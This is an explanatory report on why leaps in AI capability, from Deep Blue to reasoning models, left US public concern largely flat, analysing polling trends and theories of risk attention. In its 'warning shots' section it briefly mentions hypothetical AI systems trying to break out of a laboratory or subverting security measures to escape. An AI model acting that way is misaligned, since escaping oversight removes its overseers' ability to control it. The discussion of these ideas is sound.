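# AI capability leaps that failed to raise public risk concern

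## The question, the cases and what counts as concern

Public concern about artificial intelligence has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has asked Americans six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) puts the "more concerned" share at 37% in November 2021, 52% in the summer of 2023 and 52% in June 2026. The share was the same in 2026 as in 2023, although over those three years AI went from chatbots that often failed at school arithmetic to models that reason through a problem at length and produce new mathematics.

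No poll recorded a wave of alarm in the older cases either, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 and another won a television quiz in 2011, though that is partly because hardly anyone was polling. Each of these was a capability leap, meaning a public demonstration or release in which an AI system does something that machines could not do before. The definition concerns performance, not method, so the chess computer counts even though a 1997 essay carried by the Washington Examiner called its "brute force" calculation no kind of artificial intelligence.

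These are the capability leaps, followed by the two periods when concern clearly rose, for comparison. A tracking question is a poll question repeated in the same words over time so that answers can be compared.

| Case | Date | What the system did | Who could use it | Tracking question at the time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Blue (IBM) | May 1997 | Beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match | Nobody outside IBM | No |
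| Watson (IBM) | February 2011 | Beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Nobody outside IBM | No |
| AlphaGo (Google DeepMind) | March 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go | Nobody outside the company | No |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | June 2020 | Wrote fluent prose on almost any subject from a short prompt | Developers admitted from a waiting list | On jobs only |
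| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind) | November 2020 | Predicted the shapes of proteins about as well as many laboratory methods | Researchers, from July 2021 | On jobs only |
| DALL-E 2, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion | April to August 2022 | Made convincing pictures from written descriptions | Anyone, by the autumn | Yes |
| Cicero (Meta) | November 2022 | Negotiated with people and beat most of them at the board game Diplomacy | Researchers, who could download the code | Yes |
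| OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models | From September 2024 | Worked through hard mathematics and programming problems before answering | Paying subscribers, then anyone from early 2025 | Yes |
| *Comparison:* ChatGPT and GPT-4 (OpenAI) | November 2022 to March 2023 | Conversed, explained and wrote on request | Anyone (GPT-4 at first mostly for a fee) | Yes |
| *Comparison:* September 2026 | September 2026 | No single release, but a run of alarming news about AI | Not applicable | Yes |

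The last row calls for caution. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier. That three-point difference is within the poll's margin of error, so the case for a real rise depends on other pollsters having found one too, as YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) did in the same week. Pew's latest poll, from June, was too early to show it.

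### Four kinds of concern

Pollsters measure at least four different things under the name of concern about AI, and the four do not move together.

General concern is the share of people who say AI worries them more than it excites them, or that it will do more harm than good. The two wordings give different levels. Pew's figure for the first is 52%, while Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans believe AI does more harm than good. Gallup's figure had dipped to 31% in 2025, when Pew's barely changed.

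Worry about jobs covers both fear for the country's jobs and fear for one's own, and people can have the first without the second. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years. In Gallup polling reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete.

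Extinction concern is the share of people worried that AI could end humanity. In April 2023, the polling firm YouGov asked more than 20,000 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth"; 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A few months earlier, 27% of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Being concerned about a possibility differs from thinking it likely, so the gap between 73% and 27% is not evidence that opinion changed over the summer.

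Issue priority is how high people rank AI among the problems they want dealt with. People can fear AI without giving it high priority. In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, just 6% put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI there. Priority also depends on how much other issues matter to people. At the end of October, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest when Gallup asked voters what mattered in the 2026 midterm elections. The start of a war could push AI down such a list even while more people came to fear it.

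The release of ChatGPT illustrates how one kind of concern can change while others stay the same. Monmouth University Polling Institute asked a set of questions about AI in spring 2015 and repeated them in late January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The share saying AI would do more harm than good was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023, which the institute described as "largely unchanged" (Monmouth University Polling Institute, 2023). The share expecting thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73% (reprinted in NJB Magazine). But worry that AI could threaten the human race rose from 44% to 55% (2023 figure from Kwak, *Only 1 in 10 Americans Say "AI Will Be Beneficial"*). A computer that talks may make the old story of machines taking over seem closer to happening, without giving people a new reason to revise an already gloomy view of AI's overall balance of good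 and harm.

The two Monmouth polls are eight years apart, and ChatGPT arrived only at the end of that period. Later in 2023, Gallup did find more worry among workers about their own jobs, with 22% afraid of becoming obsolete, up seven percentage points from 2021. Lydia Saad, who directs Gallup's US social research, told Axios' *New office lingo* (2023) that ChatGPT "seems like the obvious catalyst". This is an informed guess, since the poll question mentions technology but not ChatGPT.

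A tighter example comes from the period of the reasoning models, when the trend in concern depended on the question asked. In YouGov (2025), concern about extinction rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025. The share of workers concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI was 35%, the same as in July 2023, while the share expecting AI to cut jobs in their industry had fallen from 48% to 31% since August 2024.

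### What it means for a leap to have "failed" to raise concern

A claim that a leap in AI capability did not raise public concern can rest on good evidence or on none. Pollsters may have asked the same question before and after the leap and found no change, asked only long afterwards, or not asked at all.

The image generators of 2022 are the best-documented case in which pollsters measured concern and found it flat. Pew measured concern at 37% in November 2021, before any of the three had appeared, and at 38% in mid-December 2022, when all three were in public use. The 2021 question included a short definition of AI that Pew later dropped, which could hide a small change. The December survey also came a few weeks after Cicero and two weeks after ChatGPT, so it covers those as well. Unless something else was pushing concern down at the same time, none of these releases had raised it by then.

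The reasoning models belong in the same class, but the evidence for including them is weaker. Pew's figure was 51% in August 2024, just before o1, then 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. The average held steady, but Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 over those two years and fell from 56% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. YouGov asked about AI's effects on society, and negative answers rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Someone who trusts YouGov's question over Pew's would not call the reasoning models a case of flat concern.

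The Monmouth and Gallup polls cannot show how AlphaGo affected public opinion of AI. Monmouth asked its questions a year before the match against Lee Sedol and did not repeat them until 2023. Gallup and Northeastern University mailed a large survey on AI to American households in September 2017, eighteen months after the match, but had no earlier round to compare it with.

GPT-3 and AlphaFold fall between two classes. Pew first asked about general concern seventeen months after GPT-3 appeared and nearly a year after AlphaFold's result, too late to capture the reaction to either. However, Gallup has asked workers since 2017 whether they fear that technology will make their job obsolete, and *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* puts every reading up to 2021 between 13% and 17%. On that measure alone, the two leaps count as measured and flat, though a question about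 "technology" is a poor way to detect a reaction to a protein model.

Almost no polling covers public reaction to Deep Blue and Watson. In 1987 the firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do more good than harm, and 39% said more harm. Monmouth asked the same question in 2015 and got 42%, a difference within the margin of error. Both leaps happened in the 28 years between these polls, so a panic that began with Deep Blue's win in May 1997 and faded by the end of that year would not have shown up in either one.

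These gaps are typical of the field. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) names the lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the field's main weaknesses, and the database of some 1,800 survey questions it draws on starts only in 2014. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) calls long-run comparable data on AI rare, and the YouGov series on job automation that it charts begins in January 2021. For leaps before about 2021, "failed to raise concern" mostly means that nobody has evidence of a rise.

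### Five explanations and too few cases

A leap might leave people calm for any of five reasons. According to the personal-use explanation, people begin to worry when they can try a system themselves, which almost nobody could do with Deep Blue or AlphaGo. According to the fluent-language explanation, a machine unsettles people when it talks well enough to seem to have a mind. According to the news-framing explanation, the public is as calm or anxious about a leap as the news coverage is, and a leap presented as a contest or a scientific triumph gives little cause for fear. People may also tire of novelty, so that each new announcement moves them less than the one before. Finally, a leap may fail to alarm people because it fits no danger story, meaning a familiar account from fiction or public debate of how machines come to harm people.

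Comparing the cases does little to help choose among these explanations. Deep Blue and ChatGPT differ in who could use them, in whether they talked and in how reporters could cover them, so at least three of the explanations predict the same contrast between them. Closer pairs help a little. Anyone could use the image generators, and general concern stayed flat, so public access alone is evidently not enough. GPT-3 wrote fluently but had few users, and worry about jobs stayed flat. Perhaps fluent language and public access raise concern only together, but the reasoning models had both, and Pew's figure did not move. The account fits every case if we add that the novelty had worn off by 2024, but only because we have added a condition for each case that did not fit.

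This method also has too few cases to separate the explanations reliably. Five explanations, each of which either applies to a case or does not, allow 32 combinations, but there are only ten cases: eight leaps and two periods of rising concern. The cases are not independent either. By 2024 half the American public was already more concerned than excited about AI, which left fewer people who could shift to that view. GPT-3 and AlphaFold arrived during a pandemic, when most people had another threat to worry about.

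Polls can add many more observations, but they can leave the cause of a pattern unclear, as they do for the personal-use explanation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, though the question's wording changed in the final year. Pew's measure of general concern was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, which counts against any simple claim that use increases worry. But YouGov found in 2025 that people who used AI tools at least weekly were much more positive than the general public, with 51% expecting a good effect on society and 27% a bad one. Use may reassure people, or people who like AI may use it more. The age pattern points the other way. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 50 were twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, and that adults under 30 were the most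 likely to expect AI to harm society.

If researchers randomly assign people to try a chatbot, they can be fairly sure that any later difference in worry comes from trying it, although an hour in a study is a poor substitute for a year of daily use. For years without polls, researchers can use news archives. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) measured optimism, pessimism and particular fears in thirty years of *New York Times* coverage, a period that includes both Deep Blue and Watson. But this coverage shows what journalists wrote, and readers may have felt differently.

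## What theories of public attention predict

It is easy to find an explanation that fits ten cases when their outcomes are already known. Theories developed to explain other dangers are harder to adjust to fit. The best known come from research on oil spills, nuclear accidents and pollution. Some explain why governments take up an issue, others why the public follows it for a while and then stops, and others why one hazard frightens people more than another. A leap in AI could affect any one of these without affecting the others.

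### What pushes an issue onto the agenda

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book about why the US Congress takes up some problems and ignores others. In his account, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) restates, three largely independent "streams" run at the same time: the problems competing for officials' notice, the policies that specialists propose, and the politics of parties, interest groups and the national mood. A new policy gets a brief chance when someone joins all three.

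Kingdon thought that most problems need a push to reach the policy agenda, whether from a disaster, a policymaker's personal experience or a symbol that catches on. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, then a new machine, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine, as the political scientist Thomas Birkland recounts in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019). The scanner caught on as a symbol without harming anyone because people were already uneasy about medical costs. By the same logic, an AI release should move the agenda when it sums up a worry people already have and somebody has a proposal it supports. Deep Blue's victory seems not to have met the second condition, since it is hard to name a law it would have supported.

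Birkland found Kingdon's idea of a focusing event too broad and narrowed it to events that happen at a particular time and place. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his 1997 definition. Under that definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, which falls or could fall on a particular area or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

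A capability leap usually has no victims, but it could still count as a focusing event under Birkland's definition, which includes events that only reveal a possible harm. It would also have to meet his other conditions. Deep Blue's win was sudden and public, whereas developers knew about GPT-3 long before most voters did. The image generators threatened a definable community, illustrators, while the danger that AI might end humanity is not specific to any group. Birkland's 2019 paper contains the condition that excludes the most cases. Researchers mostly use "focusing event" for an event that the main actors could not have planned in advance to their own advantage, as they might plan a protest rally. This excludes a match against a world champion, and also a product launch, since the company picks the date.

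Most capability leaps are therefore not focusing events in the strict sense, but that may not stop them from attracting attention. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 also failed the classic definition, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, yet it profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the press. Diseases tend to get attention through indicators, such as case counts, that build up over weeks or months, and AI could get it through lost jobs or reported accidents. Even events that meet every condition often change nothing. Birkland calls them "potential" focusing events because he can judge how much one mattered only in hindsight.

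### Sputnik, a demonstration without victims

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is the obvious precedent for a harmless demonstration that caused alarm. The Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, and *From Sputnik to the Moon* (Wolfensberger, 2007) treats it as a focusing event in Kingdon's sense. Several congressional committees opened inquiries, and by the following July both houses had passed the law that created NASA.

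The rocket that launched Sputnik, rather than the satellite itself, alarmed people. Wilkinson shows in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* that newspapers told readers a rocket able to put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear weapon to the United States. Wolfensberger is sure that the country would have acted differently if an ally such as Britain had launched a satellite first. Kingdon held that a crisis rarely puts an issue on the policy agenda by itself. An existing fear of nuclear war, a second Soviet satellite a month later, and an American rocket that exploded at liftoff in December all added to Sputnik's effect.

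Wolfensberger repeats descriptions of public panic and hysteria over Sputnik, but a seminar in Washington reviewed the polls a year after the launch and reached a different view. Its record, International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), cites one national poll in which 13% thought the country had fallen dangerously behind and 46% thought it was at least level with the Russians. In a Gallup sample from Washington and Chicago, 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance. The record concludes that any trauma occurred among officials in Washington, who took their cue from the newspapers.

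These polls asked about prestige and about who was ahead, and there is no measure of public worry from before the launch, so a rise in fear can't be ruled out. Still, Sputnik is better evidence that a demonstration can alarm a government than that it can alarm the public. It also suggests that an AI system would alarm either one only if they already understood what the technology could lead to, and few people who watched a computer play Go could have said how the next advance might affect them.

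### Why interest fades

Around 1970, Americans' interest in the environment grew much faster than the environment changed. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) explained this with a five-stage cycle that he thought most domestic problems go through. At first, only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then, because of dramatic events or for other reasons, the public discovers the problem and becomes alarmed, but is very confident that somebody can fix it. In the third stage, people realise how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By this time, a newer issue is usually attracting attention. Finally, the problem enters a long period of reduced attention, with occasional revivals,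 though it still gets more attention on average than it did before the public discovered it.

If AI follows this cycle, the size of a leap should have little effect on the public response. Most people would miss a large leap in the first stage, a modest one at the right moment would cause alarm, and another large one in the fourth stage would get little attention because the public had lost interest. The boredom Downs describes differs from simple tiredness with novelty because it follows a period of alarm. It might explain indifference to the reasoning models, which came after the alarm of 2023, but it cannot explain calm about Deep Blue, because there is no record of public alarm before it.

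Downs was also writing about attention, which is closer to issue priority than to general concern, so interest in AI could fall steeply while the concern measured in Pew's polls stays flat. He expected the cycle only for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not intrinsically exciting. AI may well meet the first two conditions, but companies generate new excitement about it every few months.

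### How people judge a risk

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why some hazards frighten people far more than their death tolls would suggest. His *Perception of Risk* (1987) attributes most of the difference to two groups of qualities. One is dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. The other is unfamiliarity, the sense that it is new, hard to observe and poorly understood. Deep Blue was unfamiliar but gave people little to dread. A machine that might escape human control has both qualities. Daily use should make chatbots more familiar, but it may not reduce dread of what their successors might do.

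Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed ratings collected by Slovic and two colleagues and found that people's ratings of a risk depended partly on how much they thought they personally gained from it. If people play down the risks of things that help them, a useful chatbot should make its users less worried, which is the opposite of what the personal-use explanation assumes.

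Most people learn about most risks from others. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues compare this process to a stereo receiver. Scientists, journalists, activists, officials and friends each pick out some signals, strengthen or weaken them, and pass them on. Heavy coverage, open disputes between experts, dramatic presentation and strong symbols can all raise concern. Kasperson and colleagues judged that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone, yet it brought stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. The process can also weaken concern. People stay fairly calm about smoking and about radon gas in houses, even though both dangers are well documented.

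Part of an event's effect depends on what people think it foretells, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little stir beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a genetics laboratory can cause great concern, because it suggests that nobody is fully in control and that worse may follow. Their list of events with potentially high signal value includes a scientific dispute, a leak from a waste site and the resignation of officials on grounds of conscience, but no case of a technology working as its makers hoped. On this account, accidents, disputes and resignations should raise concern about AI more than achievements do.

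The framework is less helpful for predicting how personal use of AI affects concern. Direct experience of a risk can reassure people, as it does with driving, or alarm them, as it does with floods, so either result would be consistent with the framework. The paper that proposed it called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict particular reactions.

Fear can also grow through repetition. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. People learn partly from what others appear to believe, and they adjust what they say in public to stay in good standing. Activists whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs try to start such cascades. Much depends on who speaks early and who repeats the claim, so the same leap in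 AI capability could produce a panic or no reaction. That makes the theory hard to test on a handful of cases. The theory does imply that silence can reinforce itself, because if talk of dangerous machines makes a person look foolish, others hear less of it and find it less believable.

### Fire alarms and warning shots

Fear of looking foolish is also at the centre of a long dispute among people who work on AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of the first to argue that AI could kill everyone. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75% responded to the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two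 actors feigning indifference. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough.

In Yudkowsky's reading, the students in groups were all trying to look calm while they checked whether anyone else was worried. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. He argues that no advance in AI can serve as such an alarm before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a person, because someone can always explain the advance away. When a machine does something impressive, people learn about the machine but also that the task was easier than they had thought. From Deep Blue, he mostly learned something about chess. AlphaGo impressed him more, since its methods were more general, but anyone could still say that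 Go had turned out to be easy. He expected that any public panic would come by coincidence, set off by a Hollywood film and focused on relatively trivial dangers.

Yudkowsky was mainly asking when researchers would start work on safety, and the experiment measured what people did in front of others. People don't risk embarrassment by answering an anonymous poll. His argument therefore fits a public that worries privately and appears calm, but embarrassment alone cannot explain why concern stays flat in anonymous polls. One reader who replied to him thought that home robots that speak or an "AI Chernobyl" might change public attitudes at once.

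The second of these is close to what AI safety researchers call a warning shot. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes warning shots from fire alarms. A fire alarm would be an achievement, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, that people widely agreed to treat as a sign of AGI. A warning shot is an incident, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, that reveals a danger without ending in catastrophe. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that catching a model unmistakably subverting security measures to escape would be enough, though milder versions probably would not be. *Preparing for a warning shot* holds that such incidents are more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, partly because AI systems' abilities have turned out to be uneven.

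Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that even a disaster would help much. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much* (Soares, 2022) treats COVID-19 as a practice run. He had urged colleagues to use the pandemic to win a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. By his account, few people had a stake in that research, yet governments kept funding it. He expected a weaker response to AI because it has enormous economic forces behind it and its danger is more abstract. He had some sympathy for the counter-argument that the advisers who understood the problem were young in 2020 and would have more influence next time.

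Readers of Soares objected that a single failure proves little. Governments had acted after the attacks of September 2001, and had acted on the Y2K computer bug and the risk of asteroid impacts before any disaster. But this debate was about governments, and a warning that fails to change policy may still change what people think.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, said of the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The remark is quoted in a reply posted under *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*. Since nothing terrible happened, one person could see a warning where another saw a minor bug, and the same difficulty applies to the public. The essay says that ChatGPT was a warning shot for its author, but only after years spent working out what a talking computer would mean. Birkland, who studies disasters,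 makes a similar point. He writes that an event gains attention if somebody important can make a plausible first case that it reveals something bad. This is easy with an oil spill, but when a machine has just won a board game, somebody has to supply the argument that the win reveals a problem.

### What each explanation predicts

The theories support some of the five explanations more than others. News framing has the most direct support, from Kasperson and colleagues, and the danger-story explanation draws on Kingdon, Birkland and Gwern. Downs supports the idea that people tire of an issue, but only after it has alarmed them. Personal use could raise or lower concern. None of the theories deals with machines that talk, which leaves the fluent-language explanation without direct support.

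The table gives the change in general concern that each explanation predicts, based only on what was new in each release. Fluent chatbots were already familiar when the reasoning models arrived, for example, so the flat Pew figure for those models is weaker evidence against the fluent-language explanation than it appears. The news-framing column assumes the frame that each event most readily invites. Testing that explanation requires examining the coverage first, because inferring calm reporting from a calm public would be circular. The danger-story column rests on rough judgements about which stories people know. Cicero and the image generators deserve the closest look because the explanations disagree most about them.

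| Case | Personal use | Fluent language | News framing | Tiredness with novelty | Danger story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Blue | No rise | No rise | No rise (contest) | Largest rise of all | Small rise (machine outwits human) |
| Watson | No rise | Small rise (it answered aloud) | No rise (contest) | Less than Deep Blue | Small rise (machine outwits human) |
| AlphaGo | No rise | No rise | No rise (contest) | Less than Watson | Small rise (machine outwits human) |
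| GPT-3 | No rise | Rise among those who read its output | Unclear | Less than AlphaGo | Unclear |
| AlphaFold 2 | No rise | No rise | No rise (scientific triumph) | Less than GPT-3 | No rise |
| Image generators | Rise | No rise | Unclear (art, jobs or fakes) | Less than AlphaFold 2 | Small rise (fakes and lost jobs) |
| Cicero | No rise | Rise | No rise (contest) | Less than the image generators | Rise (machine that manipulates people) |
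| Reasoning models | Gradual rise as use spreads | No rise (already fluent) | Unclear | Less than ChatGPT | Unclear |
| *Comparison:* ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Rise | Rise | Rise if reporters stressed danger | Less than Cicero | Rise (machine that talks like a person) |
| *Comparison:* September 2026 | Gradual rise at most | No rise | Rise (alarming news) | Little or no rise | Rise if the news fitted a known story |

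## What repeated polls show from 2021 to 2026

A tracking question can only detect changes between one poll and the next. Pew Research Center's six polls on general concern were roughly eight to thirteen months apart, and most of those intervals include more than one AI release.

| Field dates | More concerned than excited | Both equally | More excited than concerned | Released since the previous poll |
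| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | (first poll) |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | Image generators, Cicero, ChatGPT |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | GPT-4 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | GPT-4o |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | o1 and other early reasoning models |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | Later reasoning models |

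Concern stayed flat between the first two polls. That is a fair test of whether image generators raised concern, since they had been in public use for months by December 2022. The comparison hardly tests ChatGPT's effect, because Pew began interviewing twelve days after its release and most respondents had probably never tried it.

Pew defined AI only in 2021, describing it as programs that "are designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. Dropping the definition could have hidden a real rise in concern only if the definition had made people more worried than the bare term "artificial intelligence" does. That seems unlikely, given such tame examples.

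Less than eight months after the December poll, 52% were more concerned than excited. The share who felt equally concerned and excited had fallen by ten points, and the share who were more excited had fallen by five. Pew's figure for concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, which makes it look as though reasoning models did not raise public concern.

### How large a change has to be

Pollsters question a sample of people, and a different sample would have given slightly different answers. If 40% of the population holds an opinion and a poll questions 1,100 people, the standard error of the poll's percentage, meaning its typical distance from the true figure, is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,100), or about 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two such polls has a standard error √2 times as large, about 2.1 points, because both polls are subject to this error. If opinion has not changed,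 the two results will differ by up to 4.1 points (1.96 standard errors) in 95 cases out of 100, so a difference under roughly 4 points may be chance.

The four-point figure is optimistic because pollsters also count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample match the population, which makes the results less precise. In March 2025, YouGov gave its 1,132 respondents weights between 0.05 and 6, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.92. By a common approximation, weights that uneven multiply the error by √(1 + 0.92²), or about 1.36, which explains why YouGov states a margin of 4 points for a poll that would otherwise have a margin of 3. Two such polls have to differ by about 5.5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

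Pew's samples are larger, with 5,023 people in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026, so a change between those two polls would need to be a little over 2 points to stand out from sampling error. The sequence 52, 51, 50, 52 could occur if public opinion hadn't changed at all, or if it had shifted by a point or two. The 14-point jump of 2023 is clearly too large to be sampling error.

### Fear of extinction, before and after ChatGPT

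Concern about extinction has changed more than general concern. YouGov first asked about extinction on 3 April 2023, and the table compares each later change with the largest change that chance could easily explain. The last column assumes that every poll's weights were as uneven as those in March 2025.

| Field dates | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned | Change | Chance could explain up to | The same, allowing for weights |
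| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | | | |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | −3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% | −4 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | −3 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | +1 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | +6 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

No single fall passes the stricter test, but the falls combined do. Concern dropped ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, and chance could explain only about four. YouGov remarked on the drop at the time. The rise in spring 2025 passes narrowly and calls for some caution, because with five comparisons there is roughly a one-in-five probability of at least one apparent change by chance. By June 2025 concern was three points below its starting level, a gap too small to distinguish from no change. Extinction concern most likely eased for a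 year and a half and then returned most of the way to its earlier level.

Critics on social media and in the press pointed out a flaw in the first of these polls. Before asking about extinction, YouGov asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether people supported a pause in its development, quoting an open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". A few days later, YouGov polled 1,000 people again without that lead-in. It began with human extinction in general, let people answer that AI could not possibly cause it, and listed AI alongside eight other causes. The result was again 46%.

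In the repeat poll, AI's 46% placed it fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Some people seem to express concern about almost any catastrophe a pollster names. That should not affect the trend much, as long as their number stays about the same.

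A more serious limitation is that YouGov has no reading from before ChatGPT. Its series starts four months after the chatbot's release and shortly after the open letter, quite possibly at a peak, so it can show a decline from that level but not how much concern had risen beforehand. YouGov also found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but that survey can't be used to extend the series to 2026 because respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

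Monmouth University Polling Institute found that 44% of adults were worried about AI threatening the human race in 2015, and 55% were in January 2023. It polled 1,005 adults the first time and 805 the second. With samples that small, chance could explain a difference of about 7 or 8 points, so the 11-point rise is probably real. Most of the rise was among the "very worried", who went from 16% to 25%, while the "somewhat worried" went from 28% to 30%.

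The polls were eight years apart, so they can't show which leaps, if any, affected concern. They do offer some evidence against the simple explanation that news of new systems frightened people. The share who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI nearly tripled, from 12% to 35%, but in both years those people were about as worried about extinction as people who had heard little or nothing. However, few people had heard nothing at all by 2023, and even a vague impression of ChatGPT might have been enough to worry them.

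Monmouth's 55% in January 2023 and YouGov's 46% in April do not show that extinction concern fell, because Monmouth asked about a threat and YouGov about the end of the human race. The two firms also found opposite age patterns. In Monmouth's poll, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46% of those under 35. In YouGov's repeat poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Monmouth called a random sample by telephone, while YouGov surveys volunteers from its online panel, and young volunteers may be unusual. YouGov also found more concern among frequent users of AI tools (63%) than among people who never used them (37%), but that could reflect age, since young adults use AI more.

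Two other pairs of surveys come closer to comparing opinion before and after ChatGPT's release. *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (Jones and Skiena, 2024) compares Americans' views in March 2021 and April 2023. By the second date, people believed more strongly that AGI was possible and more firmly opposed giving it the rights of a human being. But Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports no statistically significant change in views on whether AGI should be built, with both samples weakly in favour. If that is right, a leap in AI capability can persuade people that much more powerful machines are possible without turning them against building such machines.

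The evidence for that is thin. Each sample had nearly 500 people, enough to detect only a fairly large shift. Google had also closed its survey service in late 2022, so Jones and Skiena recruited the second sample through another platform, Prolific. Any difference between the two sets of users would look like a change over time. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which draws on national surveys from 2021 and 2023, found that people's sense of threat from AI did rise. The two results are compatible, because a person can feel more threatened by a technology and still want it developed.

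### What the plateau hides

Pew Research Center's overall average stayed flat while age groups made large moves in opposite directions. These are the shares of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI, from figures Pew published in August 2026.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
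| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. From 2024, it kept rising steadily among adults under 30, while among people aged 50 to 64 it lost most of its earlier rise. The oldest group was 19 points more concerned than the youngest in 2023, but only 4 points more concerned by 2026. Excitement among the under-30s fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%. Concern among young adults therefore did not plateau, so any claim that the reasoning models left the public unmoved needs to specify the age group.

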